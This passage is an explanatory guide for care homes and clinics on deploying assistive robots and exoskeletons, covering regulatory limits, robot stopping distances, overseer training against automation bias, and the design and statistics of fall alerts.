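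The ReWalk shows how these conditions depend on one another. Saha's *Powered Exoskeletons Regulatory Background* reports that the original clearance divided users between T6 and T7 injuries, as the ReWalk 7's does, and named a therapist as the supervisor for people with injuries at T6 or higher. These people probably recover less easily from a stumble, so they need a more skilled person beside them and a more predictable floor. A man with a T5 injury who walks well in the hospital gym can't take the device home for the weekend, even if his wife has done the companion training. A woman with a T9 injury can take it home, but she is using it outside its design envelope if she keeps walking after her companion leaves to answer the phone.

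Other exoskeletons combine the conditions differently, as the table shows. The entry for HAL, a Japanese exoskeleton that picks up electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, comes from Innolitics' *HAL for Medical Use (Lower Limb Type)* (2017). (C levels are in the neck, above the T levels.)

| Exoskeleton | Who may use it | Where | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWalk, original clearance | Spinal injury, T7 to L5 | Community | Trained companion |
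| ReWalk, original clearance | Spinal injury, T4 to T6 | Rehabilitation institutions | Therapist |
| Indego, later clearance | Spinal injury, T3 to L5 | No restriction to institutions | Specially trained companion |
| Indego, later clearance | Spinal injury, C7 to L5; some people with paralysis on one side after a stroke | Rehabilitation institutions | As the maker's certification programme requires |
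| Atalante X | Spinal injury, T5 to L5; paralysis on one side after a stroke | Rehabilitation institutions | Trained operator |
| HAL | Injuries from C4 to L5 that leave enough leg movement; some more complete injuries from T11 to L5 | Medical facilities | Trained medical professionals, with a body-weight support system |

These limits change over time. The earlier Indego clearance that Saha summarises limited use with a companion to injuries at T7 and below, whereas the later one starts at T3. The original ReWalk clearance excluded stairs, but the FDA cleared the ReWalk 7 for stairs and curbs. A hospital that owns an old ReWalk and a new one therefore has two sets of limits to track, and a therapist who moves between the devices could easily apply the wrong set.

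Summaries can mislead too. A comparison table in the Atalante X file gives the Indego's environment as "Rehabilitation Institutions", although the same table quotes indications that let some people use it elsewhere with a companion. A clinic that relied on the short entry would be stricter than necessary, but another summary might lead it to be too lenient. The table also lists floor surfaces, which matter to anyone planning sessions in a carpeted therapy room. It gives smooth floors for the Atalante X, and smooth, cement or carpet for the Indego.

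### Surveying the building and screening the people

The deployer should start its check by listing all the robot's limits in one place and marking those the robot doesn't enforce itself. For a wheeled robot, the list should cover slopes, floor types, door thresholds, lift gaps, lighting, wireless coverage, maximum load and the cleaning products its sensors can tolerate. If the manual doesn't give a limit, the deployer should ask the manufacturer and keep a written record of the answer.

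The survey of the building should then find the worst conditions the robot will meet. Sales visits tend to happen on quiet weekday mornings, so the home also needs to check the corridor when breakfast trolleys are out, when the floor is wet from mopping, when visitors have parked a pram by the lift, and at night with half the lights off. The home should also measure the steepest slope and the narrowest gap beside a parked wheelchair.

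Conditions can vary greatly within one building. Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi, in *Robots in Organizations* (2008), used ethnographic observation to study an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the post-partum units worked it into their routine. On the medical units, people had little tolerance for interruptions, and traffic and clutter in the robot's path caused breakdowns, so staff came to resent it. A site survey that covered only the post-partum units would have missed these problems.

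Users are easiest to screen when the manufacturer gives definite exclusions. The exclusions for HAL include a weight above 100 kg, cognitive impairment, pressure sores, unhealed fractures and severe heart insufficiency. Most of these are already in a patient's notes, so a clinic has little excuse for missing one. Bone strength is harder to screen for because researchers have not agreed on a threshold.

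A care home may have to work out its own exclusions for robots that the medical rules don't cover. The anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out the Hug lifting robot, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and related writing, he reports that the Hug could lift only a few residents comfortably. He also reports that one resident kept trying to strip off Paro's fur, and another grew so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. The robots were not faulty, and a brief trial with each resident would have revealed most of these problems, although an attachment like that may take weeks to form.

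A home with a mobile robot should also screen people who never use it, to identify residents who walk unsteadily, can't hear the robot coming, or tend to follow or grab things.

The next step is to test the robot on the home's own floors while it carries its heaviest permitted load. A foam block or a padded dummy can stand in for a resident. The night staff should stop the robot themselves in at least some of the runs, since they will be alone with it later.

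### How far the robot travels before it stops

A robot does not stop at the moment its sensors detect somebody. It carries on at full speed while its software reacts, then travels further while it brakes. If v is its speed, t the reaction delay and a the rate at which it slows down, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the robot in the ramp example moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.3 seconds to react and detects people 1 m ahead. On a level floor it can slow by 1 m/s every second. It travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.5 m while braking, so it stops after 0.8 m, 0.2 m short of the person.

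On the ramp, the robot's braking falls to 0.5 m/s². The reaction distance stays at 0.3 m, but the braking distance doubles to 1 m, for a total of 1.3 m. The robot is still moving at about 0.55 m/s when it reaches the resident, even though its sensors and brakes are working as they did in the factory.

A gentle slope is enough to cause this. On a ramp that drops 1 m in every 20 m, gravity pulls the robot downhill at about 0.49 m/s², which cancels about half the braking of a robot that can slow at only 1 m/s² on level ground. A slope of 1 in 12, the steepest that American accessibility rules normally allow for a wheelchair ramp, would leave that robot with about 0.19 m/s² of braking and a stopping distance of 3 m. The distance would be shorter with stronger brakes and longer on a wet ramp.

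Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing down shortens it considerably. To stop within half a metre on the gentler ramp, the robot could travel at no more than about 0.57 m/s.

The level-floor figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it was calculated for a resident who is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s covers 0.65 m in the 1.3 seconds it needs to stop. To avoid a collision, the robot would have to detect that person from 1.45 m away, but it detects people at only 1 m. In this invented case, the home should have worried about its corridors as well as its ramp.

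The manufacturer should supply the real values for speed, delay, braking and detection range. If it won't, a care home can estimate the stopping distance with a tape measure, a foam block and a phone camera. The home should use the longest distance from several runs, because about half of the robot's stops will be longer than the average.

### Blocking off a place, and who may open it

After the survey and the tests, the home has to decide which limits it can leave to staff. A notice is not enough if one press of a button can send the robot somewhere it might seriously hurt a person. The installer can mark the ramp as a keep-out zone on the robot's map or remove every destination beyond it. A keep-out zone fails if the robot loses track of its position. A door or a raised strip is more dependable, but it must not obstruct wheelchairs or a fire exit, which rules out a physical barrier on most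 ramps. In that case, the home can keep the robot on another floor or choose a robot with a tilt sensor that works without the map.

Supervision requirements are harder to enforce with hardware. A robot can require a code given only to trained staff, but people tend to write such codes on notes beside the screen. The robot also cannot detect whether the person who entered the code has since left to answer a call bell.

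Someone also needs the authority to approve exceptions. The coroner in the Freeman Hospital case found no benchmark for training in new procedures, and a care home without a rule on exceptions is in a similar position when a confident member of staff wants to try something. The approver should be a named person who is not under pressure to finish that shift's work. For an exoskeleton patient, this might be the lead physiotherapist with the patient's doctor, and for a corridor or ramp, the person responsible for safety in the building.

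Approval to use the robot outside a design limit should be in writing and include the limit, the reason for exceeding it, the protection that replaces it and the date the permission ends. If the approver is asleep, the robot stays parked. This works only if the home has enough staff to manage without the robot, which is worth checking before signing a lease.

### How use drifts after approval

A care home that passes every check when the robot arrives can be outside the design envelope a few months later. Three new residents might move in, one of them with a walking frame. Someone might put a thick rug in the activities room, or move a sofa half a metre and leave too narrow a gap beside it. These are ordinary changes, and the people who make them are unlikely to be thinking about the robot.

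Software updates can change how a robot behaves. In its letter clearing the Atalante X, FDA pointed the manufacturer to guidance on which software changes need a new submission, and reminded it that it must review and approve design changes whether or not they need one. Some updates therefore reach clinics with only the manufacturer's approval. That is reasonable for a corrected spelling mistake on a screen, but if an update changes how the robot brakes or when it gives way, the home's earlier test results no longer apply. A deployer should ask for notes on each update and repeat the stopping test when the notes mention movement or sensors.

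Staff shortages especially erode supervision. Wright found that robots made work for the staff they were supposed to help, who had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents and watch them during use. Staff gave up on the Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents. An unused lift hurts nobody directly, though a worker who lifts by hand instead may hurt their back. It is worse if a home keeps using the robot but stops watching it. Time pressure can lead to either outcome, and it is hard to predict which, but a robot that moves by itself makes unsupervised use easier.

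Workarounds spread because they usually succeed. Suppose staff send the robot down the ramp four times a day, and on one trip in 200 a resident is standing where it can't stop in time. The chance of getting through 30 days, or 120 trips, without a collision is 55% (0.995¹²⁰ ≈ 0.55). After such a month, the manual may seem too cautious to the staff, even though the robot still can't stop in time on the ramp and has avoided a collision only because nobody was in its way.

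The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she described how people at NASA came to accept rocket-seal damage that the design had not allowed for, partly because earlier shuttles had returned safely. Care homes have fewer engineers and less paperwork than NASA, so staff there may never discuss a workaround at a meeting where somebody could object.

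A home should repeat the relevant part of its check whenever a resident with new needs arrives, the layout or software changes, or the number of staff on a shift falls, because an annual review would catch most of these changes too late. Managers also need to hear about workarounds, and they won't if the first person to mention one gets a warning. For example, if staff keep sending the robot down a ramp to fetch linen, the home has probably put the linen cupboard in the wrong place.

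### Whether to allow exceptions

The best argument for allowing exceptions is that a limit can reflect missing evidence as well as danger. The second Indego clearance allowed people with injuries from T3 to T6 to walk with a trained companion outside an institution, which the first had not. Some of them could presumably have done so safely a year or two earlier. Records of careful use can also help to extend a limit. Wandercraft, the French maker of the Atalante X, extended its American clearance from stroke patients to people with spinal injuries partly by using routine clinical records covering 481 patients, 40 of them with such injuries. The manufacturer-sponsored study of off-label use at three French centres also supports allowing exceptions.

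A flat ban also has drawbacks. Staff who think a rule is pointless may break it quietly, and then nobody records the conditions or the results.

However, the deployer seldom has the manufacturer's test data, so it can't tell whether a limit leaves some margin or whether exceeding it slightly will cause the failure that prompted it. Requests for exceptions will also tend to come when a shift is short-staffed and the home is least able to provide extra supervision. Staff can also easily copy an exception without its conditions. A night worker who sees the robot on the ramp on Monday, with a trained colleague walking in front of it, may remember only that the robot goes down the ramp.

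These objections matter more in some settings than in others. A patient at the French centres took the risk in the hope of a benefit, supervised by staff who had checked for contraindications and could end the session. The resident at the bottom of the ramp gets no benefit from the robot's shortcut and has no say in it. Clinical exceptions seem defensible when the patient agrees, trained staff stay within reach and somebody records every session. When a robot moves among people who have not agreed to the risk, the home should wait until the manufacturer has tested the new conditions.

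A home that could not wait would have to measure the robot's stopping distance on its own ramp, reduce the robot's speed to suit, keep residents off the ramp during each trip and send a trained worker down alongside it. The robot would then save little or no work, since the worker could carry the tray.

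## Choosing and training the people who oversee the robot

The manual in the ramp example required a trained person on duty whenever the robot was working. A care home could satisfy that rule with a signature on an attendance sheet, so the home needs a clearer idea of what that person must be able to do.

### The overseer's job

An overseer has to know how the robot's limits apply to the building. A new worker may remember "level floors only" but not realise that the passage to the laundry slopes. The overseer also has to notice faults, including those that produce no alert, such as a monitor that has stopped detecting falls.

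The overseer next has to judge how serious the fault is. A robot that pauses at a doorway may only need a moment, while one that keeps drifting towards the wall needs to stop at once. Stopping it takes practice, because the button may be on the far side of the machine and overseers should not have to search for it in the middle of the night.

Stopping the robot doesn't always make the person safe. A resident halfway through a transfer is still leaning on the lift's arms after the motors stop, and someone in an exoskeleton may be standing on legs that can't hold them. The overseer has to know how to support or lower that person, and when to call a second carer. Afterwards, a report has to reach somebody who can act on it. In the Summers case, somebody reported the broken wrist alarm, but none of the carers made sure it was replaced.

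Even a skilled overseer will be too late to prevent some collisions. The robot in the earlier example travels at 1 m/s and needs 0.5 m to brake on a level floor. If the overseer takes 1.5 seconds to see the danger and press stop, the robot travels 2 m before stopping, compared with 0.8 m when its own sensors react. An overseer can do more by refusing a dangerous trip than by interrupting one, so training should spend at least as much time on the robot's limits as on the stop button.

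Overseers also need time, which training can't supply. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (Ren, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports staffing at a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia. At one home, each staff member looked after six residents by day and 25 at night. A night worker who also has to oversee a robot will sometimes have to neglect either the robot or the residents.

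The overseer also needs the authority to park the robot for the rest of a shift, even if that makes supper late. The proctors at the Freeman Hospital knew a great deal about robotic surgery, but they had no power to intervene.

A home that runs its robot day and night also has to cover 21 eight-hour shifts a week. If each worker does five, it needs at least five trained people to have one on every shift, and nine to have two, before allowing for holidays or sickness. The second person covers the first one's breaks. A home that can't find enough trained people should run the robot for fewer hours.

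### The ReStore trial

Some of the most direct evidence on training comes from a trial of the ReStore, a soft exosuit for people recovering from a stroke. Motors at the waist pull on cables attached to a calf wrap and a shoe insole, which helps the weaker ankle push off and lift the toes. Awad, Esquenazi and colleagues (2020), in *The ReWalk ReStore™ soft robotic exosuit*, tested it with 44 users at five American clinical sites. Fourteen licensed physical therapists operated it. Users had up to five training visits, each with up to 20 minutes of walking over ground and up to 20 on a treadmill.

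Nobody had a device-related fall or a serious device-related injury. The therapists reported 11 cases of leg pain, seven skin abrasions and nine other problems, such as bruises and a blister. About 70% of the way through the trial, the manufacturer began to suspect that badly fitted components were causing most of these events. It made every site repeat the training with updated materials. Device-related adverse events then fell from 13.5% of the first 193 visits to 1.3% of the last 75.

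That is about 26 events before the retraining and one after it. At the earlier rate, the last 75 visits would have produced about ten. If the visits were independent, the chance of seeing at most one event would be roughly one in 4,000. They weren't independent, since the same person can have the same sore calf on several visits, so this calculation overstates the evidence, but luck alone is still an unlikely explanation.

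It is much harder to rule out other causes. The trial had no control group, and every site retrained. By then the therapists had fitted the suit many times and might have improved anyway. Four users had asked to withdraw, and those who remained may have found the suit more comfortable than those four did. The manufacturer also intervened after a bad run, and results tend to improve after a bad run anyway.

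Mild events are also easy to leave out of a record. A therapist who has just heard that sore legs are a sign of poor fitting may fit the suit better, but may also be reluctant to record a sore leg. A software update is a weaker explanation because the manufacturer introduced it in response to six malfunctions in the first two visits, apparently well before the retraining.

A better trial would have retrained the sites in random order, a few weeks apart, and compared each one with those not yet retrained. Even then, five sites and a handful of blisters would have provided little evidence about falls or fractures.

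The retraining probably did help, because it covered fitting, and a bad fit would cause pain and abrasions. The therapists also gave their lowest average rating, 3.1 out of 5, to the time it took to put the suit on and take it off, so they may have been rushing the fitting. If the manufacturer was right, licensed therapists at specialist centres had finished their first training without learning to fit the suit properly. A care home should not assume that a nursing qualification prepares someone to oversee the robot.

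### Automation bias and overtrust

Teaching someone to disagree with a machine is harder than teaching a manual skill such as fitting a strap. People tend to follow a machine's output, or assume all is well when it gives no alert, even when other evidence suggests otherwise. Psychologists call this automation bias. A carer who skips a check because the fall monitor is quiet, while a resident is on the floor, has made an omission error. Following a robot's wrong instruction is a commission error. Overtrust is a broader term for relying on a machine more than its performance justifies.

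Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire to test overtrust in robots. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

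When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. They followed it no matter how badly it had performed earlier. Volunteers questioned the robot only if it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

This result may not apply to a night carer, who knows the fire exits. The volunteers were visitors, and an emergency robot might well have been directing them to a better way out, so going to the back exit was not obviously foolish. Following the robot's directions to the dark room is harder to excuse. The institute also notes that simulation-based research without a realistic emergency had found the opposite, with people refusing to trust a robot after it made mistakes.

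Later work mostly supports the original finding. In a simulated building with an animated crowd, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow the robot against the crowd if it explained its directions (*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*). Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still reports that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't. But Alan Wagner worked on all three projects, so these are not independent replications.

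In the calmer setting of a home, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants interact with a companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and made several unusual requests (*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*). The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but made no substantial difference to whether they did as it asked. The type of request affected compliance more, for instance whether people could undo the result.

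*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Participants gave incorrect AI recommendations lower trust ratings on average, yet accepted half of them. A care home that asks its staff how much they trust the robot will therefore learn little about what they would do if it were wrong.

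### Warning people about failures, or letting them meet one

The easiest remedy is to tell staff that the robot makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) gives this some support. After a classification task with a faulty AI aid, 93% of participants who had received information about its errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

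Practice with a real failure seems to work better than a warning alone. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two using a simulated spacecraft life-support system and 23 engineering students. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and suggested a diagnosis. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told them after each unit which faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly during training for the other students.

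In the test that followed, the aid eventually failed to signal a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced a silent failure in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned from training. In a care home, missing that first failure might leave someone on the floor all night.

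The training did not protect the students when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, and 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from their laboratory, in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. An overseer who has practised with missed falls may therefore still believe a screen that wrongly shows a clear corridor.

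In a larger experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested wrong diagnoses specifically. The 88 engineering students had to pass a skills test before taking part, and were then warned to cross-check the diagnostic aid every time. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had seen the earlier error followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

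Six of those 11 students had skipped some of the checks. The other five had opened all the information they needed, but four of them could not correctly recall what it had shown. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An examiner who only checks whether an overseer looked at the screen would miss it, so the examiner has to ask what the screen showed.

The students' trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything for the rest of the session. In the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable operation did. This is encouraging for anyone planning a training course, but the longest sessions in the 2010 experiment lasted two hours, so it can't show whether a carer would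 still be checking two months after a course.

Dietrich Manzey, who worked on all of these experiments, also co-wrote a more pessimistic review. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. Practice with failures cut errors considerably, but nearly a fifth of the students who had it still missed a silent fault.

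### Can trained professionals catch wrong AI advice?

Engineering students in a spacecraft simulator work in very different conditions from care home staff. Trials of AI advice in medicine use real professionals, but mostly test diagnosis rather than supervision of a moving machine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the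 gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 20-hour course was not enough to protect the doctors in the trial from bad advice. Because every doctor had taken it, the trial can't show whether it helped.

A reminder at the moment of decision may also help. In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. The ratings came from three language models and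 would not flag a mistake that those models shared with ChatGPT.

Watching patients remotely is closer to an overseer's work. A study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses tested AI predictions of patient emergencies. Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, but performance fell sharply when the predictions were wrong. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the study's first author, Dane Morey, argues that people and AI together must be able to cope with a badly performing algorithm. For a care home, this means testing its staff with the robot they will oversee, including when the robot is wrong.

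Choosing experienced people helps, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A carer who has worked with frail people for 20 years will probably notice more than a new recruit, but may still defer to the robot when it is wrong.

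People can make the same error as a machine without deferring to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, while doctors who never saw the suggestion gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically significant, and many of these errors may have happened because the cases were difficult.

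Ordinary experience may not correct the habit either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system that wrongly sorted fictitious patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. The doctors struggled to learn from results that contradicted it. Bahner's students learned from a single missed alarm, perhaps because the life-support system went visibly out of range, whereas the doctors had to infer the error from a series of patients' results. If that is the reason, a trainer should point out every planted failure afterwards rather than rely on the overseer to notice it.

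Teaching staff to distrust all of a robot's output would be a mistake. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with AI support. The support led them to correct 384 errors, while 46 correct diagnoses became wrong. Refusing all of its advice would have prevented some of those 46 new errors but left the other 384 uncorrected.

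A better habit is for overseers to look at the resident and form their own opinion before checking the machine's on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends that clinicians form their own opinion first, and also recommends simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. The paper reports no robot trial of either proposal, but the first costs a care home nothing.

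### What staff say about robot training

Ren and colleagues interviewed 22 staff at the hospital and the four care homes about the Double, a screen on wheels that relatives drive remotely to visit a patient or resident. Training lasted 20 to 30 minutes, in person or by video call, and included demonstrations and safety advice. It reduced people's anxiety. One nurse said she had not touched the robot before the training because she wasn't sure about it.

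The training did not reach everyone. A programme assistant at one home had the impression that 80% of the staff didn't know how the robot worked. A supervisor at another home said that staff who had attended a session might not be working when they were needed. At a third home, the two people who regularly checked the robot didn't work at weekends or after hours, and their manager thought that colleagues who had difficulty with it then would probably not know what to do.

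Each of these sites depended on a few enthusiasts, whom the researchers call staff champions. One champion, a rehabilitation assistant, showed new colleagues how to park and charge the robot during their orientation, and a social worker who was nervous about technology learned by watching him. But a home that relies on one champion has no trained overseer when that person is on holiday.

Staff also disagreed about how they wanted to learn. Several preferred training in person, and a social worker pointed out that direct care staff don't spend the day reading email. Others asked for printouts or a video. The researchers brought bubble tea and a prize wheel to the sessions, and managers said this got people involved.

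The researchers chose people who already worked with the robot, so their colleagues probably knew even less. Some sites could not release more than two workers at once for a group interview, and training would also take workers away from residents. A half-hour introduction may be enough for a video screen on wheels, but staff need much more training to oversee a machine that lifts people.

### A programme for the care home

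A care home can reasonably train people to two levels. Everyone who works in the building, including cleaners and agency staff, should spend ten minutes at the start of their first shift learning how to stop the robot, when to keep clear of it and who to tell about a problem. Only people who have passed the full course should send it anywhere or be responsible for it. If the only person on duty is an agency worker who hasn't passed, the robot should stay parked.

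An agency worker with a certificate for the same model from another home can have shorter lessons on the controls, but still needs the full tour of the building, because the certificate doesn't cover this home's ramp. The home should also ask its agency for the same few people each time, or it will keep training workers who never return.

The full course should take place in person, on the home's own floors, while somebody else looks after the residents. It should run on both day and night shifts. Trainees should first learn the robot's limits and walk to each place those limits rule out. They can then practise stopping the robot and helping a colleague who plays the resident.

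After that, the trainer should plant failures in every function the overseer will rely on. For example, the monitor could fail to report a dummy on the floor, the screen could show a clear route when a chair is blocking it, or the robot could report a delivery as complete after taking it to the wrong room. No resident should be nearby, and a second trainer should be ready to press stop. The trainer should explain each failure afterwards and, where possible, show the trainee what they could have noticed.

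Someone other than the trainer should run the final test. It might contain ten planted faults, mixed with uneventful trips so that nobody can pass by stopping the robot every time it moves. For each fault, the observer records whether the overseer noticed it, acted in time, made the person safe and sent a report to the right place. The observer also asks what the screen showed. A sensible pass mark is all ten, because each missed fault could have injured a resident.

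### How little ten faults can prove

Even a perfect score on a ten-fault test is weak evidence that an overseer catches faults reliably. If each fault is an independent trial, someone who misses 20% of faults on average has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of catching all ten. A home that tests nine such people can expect about one of them to pass.

The table shows how the result depends on the overseer's true miss rate and on the pass mark.

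| Faults the overseer misses on average | Chance of catching all ten | Chance of catching at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 60% | 91% |
| 10% | 35% | 74% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% |

Lowering the mark to nine would more than triple the chance that an overseer who misses 20% of faults passes. Keeping it at ten would fail nearly one in five of the very good overseers who miss only 2%, so the home has to allow retakes. But retakes also help weak candidates, and an overseer who misses 20% has about a 29% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The home should therefore give more training before a retake, use different faults, and keep the scores from every attempt.

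To be 95% confident that an overseer misses fewer than one fault in ten, the home would need to see the overseer catch 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). That is too many for one afternoon, but the home can spread 30 faults over several months, with ten in the first test and five at each of four refreshers. Combining the results assumes that the overseer's ability stays the same, which is doubtful if the refreshers are far apart.

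The arithmetic also holds only if the faults are equally hard to notice. An overseer who has never learned what a lost connection looks like may miss that fault every time and catch everything else, and a test that doesn't include a lost connection won't reveal this. The faults should therefore cover each function and change from one test to the next. Because people are more alert when they know they are being tested, some refresher faults should come unannounced during a normal shift, provided a trainer is present and the fault can't endanger a resident.

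None of the experiments shows how often to repeat the training. A refresher after one month and then every three months would be a reasonable start, and the home could shorten the interval if scores fall. It should also retrain people after an accident, a long absence, or a software update that changes the robot's behaviour.

Poor scores are not always the overseer's fault. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the user, the technical design and the organisation as separate influences on automation bias. If one person misses a fault that everyone else catches, more practice is the obvious remedy, but if most of the night staff miss it, the home should check whether they had time to look at the screen and whether a busy person could notice the robot's signal.

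## Designing alerts that staff notice, believe and answer

Even a well-trained overseer cannot respond to an alert that never arrives, and may ignore one after a week of false alarms. Suppose the robot in the 40-resident home is monitoring for falls when a woman falls beside her bed at two in the morning. Its sensors have to detect the fall, and the readings have to give its software enough evidence to pass the threshold for sending an alert. The alert has to reach a phone or screen, and a carer has to notice it, believe it, get to the room and help. If no carer responds, the system should alert somebody else, which engineers call escalation.

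| Step | A typical failure |
|---|---|
| Detection | The resident falls in the bathroom, where the sensors can't see her |
| Threshold | The software dismisses a slow slide from a chair because the threshold is too high |
| Delivery | Somebody has muted the receiver, or the alert goes to the phone of a carer who left last month |
| Noticing | The carer is running a bath and doesn't hear the phone |
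| Belief | The same room has produced six false alerts this week |
| Travel | The carer can't leave another resident alone on the toilet |
| Action | The carer silences the alert at the door without looking behind the bed |
| Escalation | The second alert goes to the same phone as the first |

If each of the first seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 70% of residents who fell would get help from the first alert (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). A better sensor would improve only one of the seven steps. The manufacturer designs the sensors and usually sets the initial threshold, but most of the later steps depend on the home.

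Min and Min (2026) similarly argue in *AI in Long-Term Care* that an accurate fall detector does not protect residents if nobody has the time and authority to check its alerts and act on them. They started from professional experience and then compared it with published research, so their paper is more useful for finding weak steps than for estimating how often each one fails.

### Why most fall alerts can be false

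A detector's sensitivity is the share of real falls that produce an alert. Its false-alert rate is the number of alerts without a fall, counted here per resident per day. Staff are more likely to notice the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. If residents have F falls a week, and the detector has sensitivity s and sends A false alerts a week, then

positive predictive value = sF / (sF + A)

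Suppose the home's 40 residents have two falls a week between them, and the monitor detects 95% of falls but sends 0.5 false alerts per resident per day. Staff then receive 1.9 true alerts a week and 140 false ones (0.5 × 40 × 7), so only 1.3% of alerts are true even though the monitor misses few falls.

The home could ask the manufacturer to raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts false alerts tenfold, to 14 a week, but lowers the sensitivity to 85%. The share of alerts that are true then rises to 10.8%. The table shows how residents fare depending on how staff react. The last column is based on three minutes for each alert staff answer.

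| Setting | True share of alerts | Alerts answered (assumed) | Falls detected and answered | Staff time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1.3% | 60% | 57% | 4.3 hours |
| Higher threshold, staff respond more | 10.8% | 90% | 76.5% | 42 minutes |
| Higher threshold, staff respond as before | 10.8% | 60% | 51% | 28 minutes |

The conclusion depends on the assumed response rates. Raising the threshold helps more residents only if staff then answer more than about 67% of alerts (0.57 ÷ 0.85). At the original threshold, answering every alert would take 7.1 hours a week, which is most of a shift.

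Raising the threshold also changes why residents go without help. In a home with two falls a week, undetected falls rise from about five a year to about 16. If staff do respond more, detected falls that nobody answers drop from about 40 a year to about nine. A home that raises the threshold should therefore keep its night rounds, because they may be the only way to find a resident before morning if the system misses a fall.

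The share of true alerts is low partly because people seldom fall. *Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) cites an average of 1.7 falls per nursing home resident per year, or about 1.3 a week in a home of 40. At that rate, fewer than 1% of alerts at the original threshold would be true. Even with two falls a week, half the alerts would be true only if each resident caused at most one false alert about every five months.

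### What false alarms do to hospital staff

With the original threshold, staff would get about seven alerts per eight-hour shift, and about one true alert every 11 shifts. A carer who answered 50 alerts in a row would have roughly an even chance of never finding anyone on the floor (0.9866⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51). After that, the carer might well finish washing another resident before checking the next alert. This slower or rarer response after many false or unimportant alerts is called alarm fatigue.

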